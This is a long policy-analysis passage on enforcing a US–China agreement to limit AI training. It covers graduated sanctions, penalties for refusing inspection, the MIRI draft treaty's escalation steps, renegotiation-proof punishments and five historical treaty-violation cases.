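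US officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that combining one with regulation "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and offered to meet with laboratories that have specific concerns. Firms can also ask the Justice Department to review a planned collaboration in advance. A 2014 policy statement supports sharing technical information about cyber threats, but according to Mondaq it does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or on release dates.

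Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. One warned that a Supreme Court precedent may prevent agencies from weighing safety benefits against a loss of competition. If so, a slowdown might be illegal even with proof that it makes AI safer.

If firms try to enforce a pact themselves, penalties for moving too fast would make it more effective but also make it look more like a cartel. The White House accord does not resolve this problem, because it contains no penalties.

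If a government imposed the same limits by law, firms could comply without making an agreement with their competitors. The United States and China could therefore negotiate limits and each enforce them on its own firms. But a government might ignore a violation that gave its country a lead, so the agreement would also have to penalise a state that failed to act against its own firms.

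## Arranging sanctions in steps

A fine large enough to deter a secret data centre would be excessive for a report filed three weeks late, so most legal systems scale penalties to the seriousness of the offence. The theory of repeated games supports this less than one might expect, because in the theory a threat that works never has to be carried out, so making it harsher does no harm.

### Why theory favours the harshest threat

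*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) works out which punishments to threaten in games where players see each other's moves perfectly. Under an *optimal penal code*, each player faces the threat of the worst punishment that the others would be willing to carry out. Abreu showed that one punishment per player is enough, whatever that player did and whenever it happened. Fudenberg and Maskin describe the result as showing that a very restricted set of strategies can sustain any outcome that an equilibrium can sustain.

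In the running example, the harshest credible punishment is a permanent race. A country can always get at least 0 by racing, so the other country cannot push its payoff any lower. Under a simple penal code, Country 2 would therefore end cooperation forever even for a violation as minor as a missing form.

Ending an agreement after one alarm is a bad idea because the alarm may be false. In the earlier example, doing so cut the agreement's value from 0.9 to 0.17 per month. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review of models of shared natural resources, points out that penalties that grow with the number of past violations leave room to recover from a mistake.

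A single punishment can also fail when the evidence is perfect. Abreu's result applies to games in which everyone moves at the same time. *When and How the Punishment Must Fit the Crime* gives examples of games with several moves per period in which players can sustain an outcome only if the punishment depends on both who deviated and how. An AI agreement resembles these games because if inspectors find a forbidden run under way, the other members have to react before it ends, and they need a different response than they would for a missing report.

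### Leaving a violator something to lose

Penalties should also rise with the gravity of the offence so that someone who has committed a small one still gains by stopping there. In Stigler's example, a thief who would lose a hand for stealing five dollars may as well steal $5,000. Stigler introduced economists to the term *marginal deterrence* for this idea in 1970, according to Freakonomics' *Sir Thomas More*, which traces the idea to the eighteenth-century Italian criminologist Cesare Beccaria.

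Suppose an AI agreement has a single fine of 14, whichever rules a country breaks and however many. Country 1 has missed a deadline for declaring a data centre, and there is an 80% chance that the other members will notice. It is also thinking about building an undeclared cluster, which would gain it 6.4 over a year. An undeclared cluster has a 50% chance of setting off an alarm, and a country without one has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

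Country 1 already has an 81% chance of paying the fine because it missed the deadline. Building the cluster raises that chance to 90%, which adds only 1.3 to the expected fine, so Country 1 builds it. If the cluster had a separate fine of 14, on top of a small one for the late declaration, building it would add 6.4 to the expected fines and cancel the gain.

Friedman and Sjostrom (1993), in *Hanged for a Sheep*, ask whether the more serious crime should always get the heavier punishment. Under the deterrence formula, it need not. A forbidden run in a declared centre is serious, but if sensors catch 95% of such runs within a month and raise false alarms 1% of the time, a fine of about 0.5 removes the gain. Failing to explain a gap in the training logs may need a larger fine because it is harder to detect. The formula includes only the violator's gain, so where a violation could greatly harm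 others, members should add a margin to the fine in case they have underestimated that gain.

### What a second alarm adds

Early alarms are often false, but repeated alarms help to separate mistakes from cheating. Suppose that one member in 20 is cheating despite the penalties, perhaps because its leaders misjudge their chances. If an alarm flags 50% of violators and 5% of honest members, a country flagged once has a 34% chance of being guilty. That chance rises to 84% after two independent alarms and 98% after three.

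Alarms about the same country may not be independent, however. An honest laboratory with faulty record-keeping software will miss one deadline after another. Suppose that nine in ten honest members have a false-alarm rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of 41%, so that the average is still 5%. Two alarms then raise the chance of guilt to only 44%. The first step should therefore require the country to find and repair whatever caused the alarm. After the repair, another alarm is much stronger evidence of guilt.

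Criminal law raises the same issue. *Strict or Graduated Punishment?* (Shimao and Nakamaru, 2013) notes that theoretical studies justify harsher penalties for repeat offenders partly by the risk of convicting innocent people and partly by offenders' learning.

### Whether the first violation becomes free

An obvious objection to a mild first sanction is that it does little to deter a single violation. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) illustrates graduated sanctions with a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are years in jail. A player who defects while the other cooperates serves one year less than by cooperating. The institution then adds λk years, where k is the player's number of defections and λ sets the severity. If k includes only earlier defections, the first one carries no penalty. With λ at 0.5, the first defection saves a full year, the second half a year and the third nothing.

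Harré expects forward-looking players to avoid building up penalties even if the first violation brings only a light one. But a player that plans to defect once and then comply never reaches the heavier penalties. The record can deter a first violation only if it disadvantages even a country that complies from then on.

False alarms supply that cost. In the running example, each alarm about an undeclared cluster has to cost a country about 14.2. Suppose that a country with a clean record pays a fine A for its first alarm and a higher fine B for every later one, and that the record never expires. Even if it complies from now on, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm each year. At a discount rate of 1% per month, a loss of 1 per year starting next year is worth 7.8 today, so losing a clean record costs 0.05 × 7.8 × (B − 14.2). The first fine only has to make up the rest:

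A = 14.2 − 0.39(B − 14.2).

If B is 40, a first fine of 4 is enough. If B is a little over 50, the first step can be just a warning. B is then still below 56, the point at which a country that values membership at 10 per year would rather leave than pay.

Arranging sanctions in steps does not save honest countries anything on average. A country with a clean record still expects to lose 0.7 per year to false alarms, whether through an immediate fine or the burden of a bad record. The steps do shift the largest fines to countries with two or more alarms against them, which are more likely to be guilty. A government may also find it easier to accept a warning for an honest mistake than a fine of 14.

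Raising the penalty with each violation doesn't deter a government that doesn't care about its record, such as one whose leader is about to leave office or one planning a breakout. If a single violation would get it what it wants, only the penalty for a first violation can deter it.

### Evidence from villages and laboratories

The best-known argument for increasing sanctions in steps comes from Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of how communities manage shared pastures, forests, fisheries and water. The long-lasting institutions she examined included mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation communities in Spain and the Philippines. The youngest was more than 100 years old and the oldest more than 1,000. In the Japanese villages, guards could settle a small offence in the common forest for some cash or sake, but the village could ostracise serious or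 repeat offenders and eventually banish them.

Ostrom made graduated sanctions one of her design principles for lasting institutions. She thought a small penalty reminded an offender that others were watching and assured everyone else that cheats were noticed. A heavy fine on someone with an unusual problem might only cause resentment.

We cannot tell from her cases how much the steps themselves contributed, because the same communities also had clear boundaries, local monitoring and ways to settle disputes. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found good support for her principles overall, but field studies of this kind have the same difficulty. *Taking sanctioning seriously*, a historical study of European commons over several centuries, found that communities did not always prefer sanctions for preventing or dealing with free-riding.

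In a laboratory experiment reported in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources* (van Klingeren and Buskens, 2024), participants shared a resource under either strict sanctions or graduated ones, which depended on a person's history of violations. Graduated sanctions worked better in the long term. One possible reason is that people need time to acquire a record worth worrying about, but the result alone doesn't establish this. The results only partly supported the idea that it helps to let groups choose their sanctions instead of having the experimenters impose them.

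Evidence from computer simulations is more mixed. In *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning* (Zosh, Pape and colleagues, 2024), graduated sanctions emerged when a simulated planner set the rules for agents that learned by trial and error. Shimao and Nakamaru let both cooperation and punishment evolve among 2,500 simulated individuals, who played in groups of four and could give up some of their own payoff to harm members who contributed too little. Graduated punishers did more harm the less a member contributed, while strict punishers severely punished everyone below a threshold. The steps therefore depended on how serious the offence was, and the players kept no records.

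Without punishment, contributions stayed at about 6% of the maximum among fixed neighbours and 4% among random partners. Punishment raised both, but strict punishment did better among neighbours and graduated punishment did better among random partners. The United States and China will face each other for decades, so they look more like the neighbours. But part of the effect may be peculiar to the model, because harming a neighbour can benefit the punisher directly. Individuals with low scores die sooner, and their neighbours' offspring can take the empty places.

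This evidence supports using steps for frequent, minor violations that members can put right, but it is almost no guide to breakouts among a few rival powers. Villagers, like states in an AI agreement, largely police themselves, make honest mistakes and need to go on dealing with each other. However, a farmer who steals water cannot use it to take over the river. Students in a laboratory play for small sums, and none can win decisively enough to end the game. A village of a hundred households can also banish one of them with little harm to the rest, whereas expelling one party to a two-power agreement ends the cooperation.

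### What should move a country up a step

Penalties are usually heavier for serious or repeated violations. The certainty of the evidence may matter more, because increasing penalties with certainty can reduce what honest members lose on average.

Suppose the alarm about undeclared clusters is split into two alarms. Photographs of an undeclared site appear in 30% of cases with a violation and 0.5% of cases without one. Odd electricity readings alone appear in 20% of cases with a violation and 4.5% of cases without one. The combined rates are still 50% and 5%. If members impose fines only when there are photographs, the fine has to rise from 14 to about 22. But an honest country now expects to pay 0.1 per year instead of 0.7, because it almost never triggers the photograph alarm. Members can use the electricity readings to decide where to send inspectors.

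#### Penalising a refusal to be inspected

Inspectors cannot follow up such a lead if the host turns them away, so an agreement needs a penalty for refusal. Suppose the penalty for a discovered cluster is 20 and inspectors would find it with 90% probability. A violator that admits them then faces an expected penalty of 18. If the penalty for refusal is only 5, the violator will refuse, and the real penalty for building a cluster becomes 5. The penalty for refusal therefore has to be at least 18.

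With that penalty in place, members can act on a violation they cannot prove. When a government requests an inspection based on secret evidence, a violator expects to lose at least 18 whether or not it lets the inspectors in. If informants and satellites lead members to the right site half the time, a government that builds a cluster expects to lose at least 9, which is more than the gain of 6.4.

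An honest country that would lose 2 by exposing commercial or military secrets still prefers to admit inspectors. If it would lose more than 18, perhaps because the data centre shares a building with a missile command, it would refuse and face the same sanctions as a guilty country. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar problem by allowing *managed access*, which lets a host cover sensitive equipment as long as it helps inspectors settle the question in some other way.

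### A schedule for the running example

With an allowance for false alarms, the smallest penalty that deters is

S ≥ (g/(r(p − q)))(e^(rL) − 1).

The table applies this to three violations at a discount rate of 1% per month, with illustrative figures for each. Penalties are again measured in months of compliance benefit, so a penalty of 0.2 equals about six days of that benefit.

| Event | g | L | p | q | Smallest penalty | Possible form |
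|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late declaration | 0.05 | 3 months | 80% | 10% | 0.2 | Published warning and a short delay to a chip shipment |
| Unexplained gap in training logs | 0.1 | 6 months | 60% | 10% | 1.2 | Suspension of chip deliveries for some weeks |
| Undeclared cluster | 0.5 | 12 months | 50% | 5% | 14 | Loss of benefits for about 15 months, or a forfeited deposit |
| Refusal of inspection | – | – | – | – | At least the expected penalty for what inspectors might have found | The same as for the suspected violation |
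| Potential breakout | – | – | – | – | No later penalty is reliable | Immediate action to stop the run |

The penalty for a cluster is about 65 times the penalty for a late declaration. The gain from the violation is only ten times as large, but it lasts four times as long, and a cluster is harder to detect.

Suppose that members check declarations four times a year, check logs twice and look for hidden clusters once. Under this schedule of sanctions, an honest country loses about 1 per year to false alarms, a tenth of the 10 that membership is worth to it. If all three violations carried the same fine of 14, it would lose 9.2 per year, mostly for late paperwork, and would have almost no reason to stay.

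The response to a potential breakout has to skip the gradual steps, because a warning followed by a larger fine a year later would come after the violator had gained its lead. In the earlier example, deterrence required at least a one-third chance of a response within the window. Members therefore have to act on the first serious alarm, when they are least sure that it is true. If only one country in 100 is attempting a breakout, and alarms are ten times as likely for that country as for each of the others, only 9% of alarms will be true.

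The first response should therefore be fast but easy to reverse. Members could halt the suspected run, put seals on the chips and suspend deliveries while inspectors visit. If they find nothing, the country has lost a few days of computing time. An air strike on an innocent country's data centre would do far more damage, and nobody could undo it.

### How the MIRI draft escalates

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out steps but doesn't specify the size of sanctions. A country that is the subject of a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the agreement's Executive Council can approve a *challenge inspection* of a suspected site, and the host country must grant access within 24 hours. After finding a violation, the council may require more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions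 or recommend "Protective Actions". These actions include cyberattacks on AI projects, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

Protective Actions are a last resort. Unless time is short, members should first try measures such as trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The exception is necessary because 10,000 H100s could finish a forbidden run in about three days, before the accused country had to explain itself.

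The draft lets the council decide how to match the response to the violation. This allows members to respond to cases they did not foresee, but a government considering a violation cannot work out how much more it would lose for a larger one than for a smaller one, and marginal deterrence depends on that difference.

A larger problem is that the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own data centres. They are the council's only two members at the start, and the council needs consensus to approve an inspection or make any other "proactive" decision, which would seem to include finding a violation. The middle steps could therefore fail between the two countries that matter most, though they would work against smaller members. Each country could still restrict trade on its own, and the draft allows a single member to take Protective Actions if it has "credible evidence"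 of a project aimed at superintelligence. But a country might have to choose between trade restrictions and Protective Actions without the inspection that could have confirmed or ruled out its suspicion.

Leaving the accused country out of the vote would let its accuser decide alone. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections, avoids this by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. In a council of two, both members would have to vote against an inspection to stop it. The MIRI draft already limits inspections to 20 per year in any one country, which would restrain abuse.

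Elsewhere, the draft does make members act without proof of intent. Officials can refuse to let a monitored training run start if the country doesn't give them enough access to the data for it. Any unauthorised development above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so accusers don't have to prove the developer's intent. Mistreating a whistleblower is a violation in itself. Refusing a challenge inspection would also break the agreement, but the draft sets no specific penalty for it. A designer could add one at the level calculated above.

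The draft also commits members not to retaliate against Protective Actions that are necessary and proportionate. A country that takes such an action must publicly state its purpose and the conditions for ending it. The council reviews the action afterwards, but the country that took it may have a veto there too. A nuclear power seems very unlikely to accept a strike on its territory just because a treaty described such strikes as unprovocative. Between the United States and China, the top step is probably credible only in forms short of open attack.

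### Models of sanctions in an AI race

Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues have studied when sanctions help in an AI race. In their models, developers race in pairs for a large prize, and each chooses whether to take safety precautions. A developer that skips them moves s times as fast but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Developers copy strategies that earn more, so those strategies spread through the population.

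When the prize is much larger than the other payoffs, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if the probability of disaster is above 1 − 1/s. But unsafe behaviour still tends to spread unless that probability is above 1 − 1/(3s), because an unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe one. If skipping precautions makes a developer 50% faster (s = 1.5), the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Sanctions can help between these thresholds, where developers race even though all would be better off taking precautions.

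*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and Santos, 2021) adds punishment to a model of the AI race. A safe developer can slow down an unsafe rival, though doing so may slow the safe developer too. If the unsafe developer is 50% faster, the punishment has to cut its speed by at least a third to cancel its advantage, and by more if punishing also slows the punisher. Unlike a fine, such a sanction takes away the lead itself, so it can help against a breakout if it comes early enough.

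Punishment can also do harm in the model. If the probability of disaster is below 33%, developers do better on average without precautions, so punishing those who skip them only slows useful innovation. Rewarding safe developers avoids this problem in several of the cases studied. However, the comparison includes only the developers' payoffs, and a disaster that also harmed everyone else would justify sanctions at a much lower probability.

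In a 2022 paper on voluntary safety commitments, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues let developers choose whether to promise to act safely and punished only those who broke the promise. This led to good outcomes in every short race they examined, including those where punishing all unsafe developers had done harm. The result supports sanctioning members that break an agreement they chose to join.

The MIRI draft goes further and allows Protective Actions against countries that never joined, on the grounds that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. The race models do not include that danger. They also have no graduated sanctions, since the punishment is the same for a first violation and a tenth. Whether graduated sanctions would work better than a fixed slowdown in such a race is unresolved, and probably depends on how many rounds are left when a possible violation is first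 detected.

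## Making sure that a late sanction is carried out

In January 1961, the American strategist Fred Iklé published an article in *Foreign Affairs* called "After Detection—What?" The United States and the Soviet Union had been negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and most of the debate was about how to detect violations. Iklé argued that detection deters nobody unless the injured country can respond effectively. A violator might discourage the response, get around it or endure it.

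*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) lists four possible consequences of being caught: world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and measures that go further. According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001), Iklé expected little from world opinion because people soon forget violations. He also thought that restoration alone was a weak deterrent, because a violator might expect to gain if it escaped detection and, if caught, to end up no worse off than if it had never signed.

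In the running example, restoration means that Country 2 starts racing, which cuts Country 1's payoff from 1.5 per month to 0. Country 1 would also have had 0 without an agreement, so its months of cheating left it better off than if there had been none. But if it had complied, it would have kept getting 1 per month. Restoration therefore deters a government that values mutual restraint, but not one that signed only to gain an advantage. To deter the second kind, Iklé wanted the injured country to show in advance that it would accept higher military spending and a more dangerous competition.

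### Why members forgive

A race hurts the country that starts it as much as the country it is meant to punish. With a 12-month lag and a 50% chance of detection, Country 2 has to race for about 14 months to impose the required penalty of 12.7, and it loses 12.7 itself. Once the violation is over, both countries would gain by skipping the race and returning to compliance. If they bargain as equals and split that gain evenly, each avoids the loss of 12.7 and neither pays the other. Country 1 then keeps everything it gained by cheating, and if it foresees this, the threat of a race does not deter it.

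In a larger coalition, each member would also rather let others impose the punishment. Suppose that ten countries supply a violator with chip-making equipment, and an embargo would cost each of them 0.3. A successful embargo would be worth 2 to each country, but each one that joins raises the chance of success by only 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.2 to it. Every supplier then prefers to stay out, although all ten would be better off if they all joined.

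Some members may not feel threatened by a violation. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern governments showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian governments showed little interest in Iraq's. Doubtful evidence also gives reluctant members an excuse not to act. In the 1980s, the United States failed to convince many of its allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using toxins known as "Yellow Rain" in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts thinks such failures damaged American credibility, but adds that some governments must find it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in sanctions. Disputing the evidence is even easier when the violation cannot be verified.

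### Penalties that nobody wants to cancel

Game theorists call an agreement *renegotiation-proof* if its members would not jointly want to cancel its punishments when they come due. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) defines two versions of this requirement for two-player games. An agreement is *weakly* renegotiation-proof if it never leads the players into a situation that both like less than another situation the same agreement could produce. It is *strongly* renegotiation-proof if, in addition, no other weakly renegotiation-proof agreement would make both better off at any stage.

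Punishing a violation with a permanent race fails even the weak test. The agreement starts with both countries complying, which they both prefer to racing, so after a violation they would want to restart it.

Farrell and Maskin solve this by making the punishment benefit the country that imposes it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the player who cheated has to cooperate for a while as the other defects. Suppose that in the running example, a country that complies alone gets −0.5 per month. After a nine-month violation that Country 2 was certain to detect, Country 1 has to comply for a little over three months while Country 2 exceeds the cap. Compared with mutual compliance, Country 1 loses 1.5 in each of those months, which is enough to cancel its gain from the violation. Country 2 gets 1.5 per month instead of 1, so it has no reason to forgive. Country 1 accepts the punishment because refusing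 would only restart it and postpone the return to normal compliance.

Players who are patient enough can use punishments like this to sustain any payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma that both prefer to permanent defection. *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) identifies a faulty step in Farrell and Maskin's general proof and repairs it under slightly stricter conditions. The punishment in the running example does not depend on that proof, since the payoffs above can be checked directly.

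Renegotiation limits cooperation more in some other games. When two firms compete on price, Farrell and Maskin find that an agreement to share the monopoly profit survives only if each firm gets at least about 32% of it. When the firms choose quantities, each needs more than a ninth of the profit. A firm with a very small share has so little to lose that no punishment can deter it from cheating while leaving its rival as well off as before. An AI agreement that gave the weaker country almost nothing could have the same problem.

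Letting the injured country exceed the cap is also an awkward punishment for an agreement meant to prevent dangerous training runs, because three months is long enough for a breakout. A payment from the violator would give the injured country the same reason to insist on the punishment without permitting another dangerous run.

### Why large agreements are harder to enforce

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied treaties that no outside authority enforces. He used two models, one of them a repeated game with renegotiation, and came to doubt that such treaties can achieve much. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) derived a simple limit on the number of members.

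In the simplest version of the later model, each country that complies provides a benefit of 1 to every member, including itself, and pays a cost of c, which is more than 1. If all N members comply, each gets N − c. A member that cheats must later comply alone while all the others stop complying, for as long as it cheated. During that punishment, each of the others gets a benefit of 1 from the cheat's compliance and pays nothing. If they forgave the cheat, each would get N − c. They are willing to punish only if

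N − c ≤ 1, or N ≤ 1 + c.

Barrett concludes that countries can sustain full cooperation on a global scale only when they have little to gain from it. Suppose that 150 countries negotiate a treaty. If compliance costs each country 149, full cooperation is credible, but it brings each a net gain of only 1. If compliance costs 4, full cooperation would bring each country a net gain of 146, but at most five countries could sustain cooperation. If one of the 150 cheated, the other 149 would rather forgive it than lose so much by ending their own cooperation.

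The limit on treaty size depends on every other member punishing the cheater. *A Climate Agreement with Full Participation* (Froyn and Hovi, 2008) showed that the limit can disappear if only some members punish. When the cost of complying is 4, four punishers are enough for a treaty of any size. A country gains 3 by cheating for a month and loses 4 when four others stop complying for a month. Each of those four saves 4 by not complying and loses 4 in benefits, so forgiving the cheater would not make them better off. In a treaty with 150 members, the other 145 would still suffer from the punishment and might press for forgiveness.

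Two countries always satisfy Barrett's condition in a prisoner's dilemma, so the condition does not rule out an agreement between the United States and China. If many others join, the treaty should name a few members that can impose a sanction with little harm to themselves. Such a sanction is easier to impose with chips than with clean air, because a supplier can cut off one buyer and keep selling to the rest.

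Barrett also argues that a treaty that can stop members from leaving can stop them from cheating too, because the worst a cheat can do is behave as if it had left. This holds in his model because everyone sees a violation at once. With a nine-month lag, a secret violator gets 1.5 per month until the others respond, whereas a country that leaves openly faces a race almost immediately. An AI agreement may therefore keep its members and still fail to make them comply.

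### How five treaties dealt with violations

#### The missile treaty between the United States and Russia

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. In November 2018, Dan Coats, then US Director of National Intelligence, said that Russia had begun testing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729, in the late 2000s. Russia flew the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over short distances from a mobile launcher. Only the two sets of tests together showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

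In 2013, the United States raised concerns with Russia about a missile that it believed violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and in July 2014 it publicly accused Russia of a violation. It restricted exports to two Russian companies in December 2017, suspended its own obligations under the treaty in February 2019 and left the treaty that August. Russia denied the violation throughout and kept the missile.

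Nearly six years passed between the first complaint and the suspension, so faster detection alone would not have produced a fast response. Washington had reasons to wait, since it hoped to bring Russia back into compliance and leaving the treaty would free Russia to deploy the missile openly. The case does not show that an earlier suspension would have worked. American officials also wanted to match China's missiles, which the treaty did not limit, so the violation may not have been their only reason for leaving.

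#### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a procedure called *snapback*. Any remaining party could notify the UN Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia or China could veto new sanctions, but they could not use a veto to stop the old ones from returning, because any permanent member's veto would block the resolution to keep them lifted.

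Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019. It announced this, and inspectors confirmed it within days. France, Germany and the United Kingdom did not trigger snapback until 28 August 2025, less than two months before the option expired. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran resumed talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. No agreement followed, and only four of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted. The sanctions returned on 28 September, but Russia and China refused to recognise them.

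Snapback removed the veto as planned, but someone still had to trigger it, and that took more than six years. The case is weak evidence of whether the threat deterred Iran, because the United States had left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. By the time Iran broke the limits, it had already lost much of the benefit that compliance was supposed to bring.

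#### A banned gas that reappeared in the atmosphere

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by phasing out the chemicals that damage it. One of them, CFC-11, was used mainly to make insulating foam, and countries had to stop producing it by 2010. In May 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions had risen by about 25% since 2012, which suggested new production. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam makers using CFC-11. A year later, Rigby and colleagues traced 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

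China began inspecting foam factories in mid-2018, and by 2019 global CFC-11 emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase. The other parties imposed no penalty on China. Scientists detected the violation from outside the country and helped end it without foreign inspectors on site. But China's government gained little from the illegal production and had good reasons to stop it, so the case is a poor guide to what a state would do about its own secret AI project. Ending the violation also did not undo all its effects, because foam made with CFC-11 leaks the gas for decades.

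#### Canada and the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries for 2008–2012. A country that exceeded its limit would have to subtract 1.3 times the excess from its allowance for the next period. It would also lose the right to sell allowances and would have to submit a plan for returning to compliance.

The extra 30% was meant partly to discourage delay, but it was too small for a country as impatient as the one in the running example. At a discount rate of 1% per month, it offsets a delay of only about 26 months, and a payment of 1.3 due in five years is worth only about 0.71 today. Such a country would gain by putting off its cuts until the next period, and by putting them off again when that period came.

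The Kyoto Protocol's penalty also depended on the violator's cooperation. Each country negotiated its own limit for the next period, so it could ask for a looser one to offset the penalty or refuse any limit. Canada was far above its target when it gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011. Its environment minister said that staying and meeting the target would cost about C$14 billion. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, two weeks before the period ended and years before anyone could have applied the penalty. The agreement on limits for 2013–2020 came into force only on the last day of 2020.

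Canada's case shows that a penalty taken from a country's future allowances fails if the country can leave first. The penalty may still have been useful, since the countries that stayed met their targets, though many had the help of bought allowances or an economic slump. A larger penalty might not have kept Canada in, and might have led it to leave sooner.

#### Tariffs and the World Trade Organization

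When a government breaks the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) and does not correct the breach, the injured country may impose tariffs in return. The tariffs may not exceed the continuing harm, and they do not cover harm done before the deadline for compliance. In the earlier formula, S is zero. A violator that stops by the deadline keeps what it has already gained from the violation and loses only the future gains.

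In March 2002, the United States put tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The WTO's appeals body ruled against them in November 2003, and the European Union prepared tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs on 4 December, before the European ones took effect. By then, the tariffs had protected the American steel industry for more than 20 months, and the United States faced no penalty for them.

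The threat may have ended the violation, but it did little to deter a government from starting one. It is also unclear how much the threat contributed, because American companies that used steel had been campaigning against the tariffs and the administration said the tariffs had achieved their purpose.

#### Comparing the lags

| Case | Start | Detection | Finding | Response | Start to response | Outcome |
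|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Late 2000s | By 2013 | July 2014 | US suspension, February 2019 | About ten years | Treaty ended; Russia kept the missile |
| Iran | July 2019 | Within days | Snapback notice, August 2025 | UN sanctions, September 2025 | Six years and three months | Russia and China rejected the sanctions |
| CFC-11 | About 2013 | Published May 2018 | Source traced, May 2019 | Chinese inspections from mid-2018 | About five years | Emissions fell back by 2019 |
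| Kyoto (Canada) | 2008 | Annual emissions reports | None | None | No penalty | Canada left in December 2012 |
| WTO (US steel) | March 2002 | Immediate | November 2003 | European tariffs threatened for December 2003 | About 21 months | US lifted the tariffs |

The implementation delay was longer than the detection lag in the two security cases, and for Iran it made up nearly all of the total. The three months assumed in the running example are therefore optimistic unless members prepare the sanction beforehand. These five cases cannot show how often treaties deter violations, because they are all well-known disputes and a prevented violation has no dates to record.

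### Whether violators need punishment or help

Some legal scholars think this emphasis on punishment is misplaced. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue that most treaty breaches are not deliberate attempts to gain by cheating. A treaty may be unclear, a government may lack the money or administration to carry it out, or circumstances may have changed since it signed. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use in such cases, and governments seldom impose them. Chayes and Chayes think clearer rules, technical help and discussion would do more to improve compliance.

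Chayes and Chayes give reasons why governments tend to comply without being threatened. A state need not sign a treaty that is against its interests. Negotiating a treaty can change how officials see those interests, and once it is in force, officials follow it as a matter of routine. An official who proposes to break it has to persuade the others. Weighing the advantages and disadvantages of every obligation again would take time that governments need for other things. Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and they treat the tendency to comply as a useful assumption, not an established fact.

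Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high and that enforcement has played little part in it. They argue that this is often because governments write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway, so no threat is needed to make them comply. If treaties required larger changes, governments would be more tempted to cheat, and members would need stronger enforcement.

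Barrett tested what would follow if Chayes and Chayes were right and every country complied with every treaty it signed. He found that many countries would still stay out of demanding treaties and benefit from other countries' restraint. In the version of his model described above, perfect compliance does not increase the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation.

The five cases partly support both sides. The revival of CFC-11 looks like a failure of local control, which fits Chayes and Chayes's account. Russia's missile programme and the American steel tariffs were deliberate policies that advice on how to comply would not have changed. A strict cap on AI training would demand a lot from any government that believes a lead in AI could decide its security, so Downs and colleagues' warning applies to the cap. Help with compliance would be better suited to late reports, confused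 records and companies that break the rules without their government's knowledge.

### Deposits held in advance

Members could avoid the need to collect fines by requiring each country to deposit money before the limits take effect. *Providing Public Goods in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2009) analyses such a scheme. Every country first decides whether to pay a deposit. If any country refuses, the others get their money back and no agreement begins. If all pay, each gets its deposit back only after it has done its part. A large enough deposit makes compliance worthwhile, and since one refusal would prevent the agreement, each country also has a reason to pay.

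In the running example, the deposit has to be at least 14 to deter an undeclared cluster. If it earns interest of 0.3% per month and the country discounts at 1%, tying up the money costs the country about 0.1 per month, a tenth of the benefit of compliance. The scheme is therefore affordable in the example, though a real government might struggle to explain to voters why it had sent a year's worth of benefits to a foreign account.

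Renegotiation affects who should receive a forfeited deposit. If the deposit is supposed to go to an outside charity, the violator and the injured country could both gain by agreeing to split it equally instead. If the whole deposit goes to the injured country, that country has no reason to settle for less, but it has a reason to make false accusations. The body that decides on guilt therefore has to be independent of the injured country.

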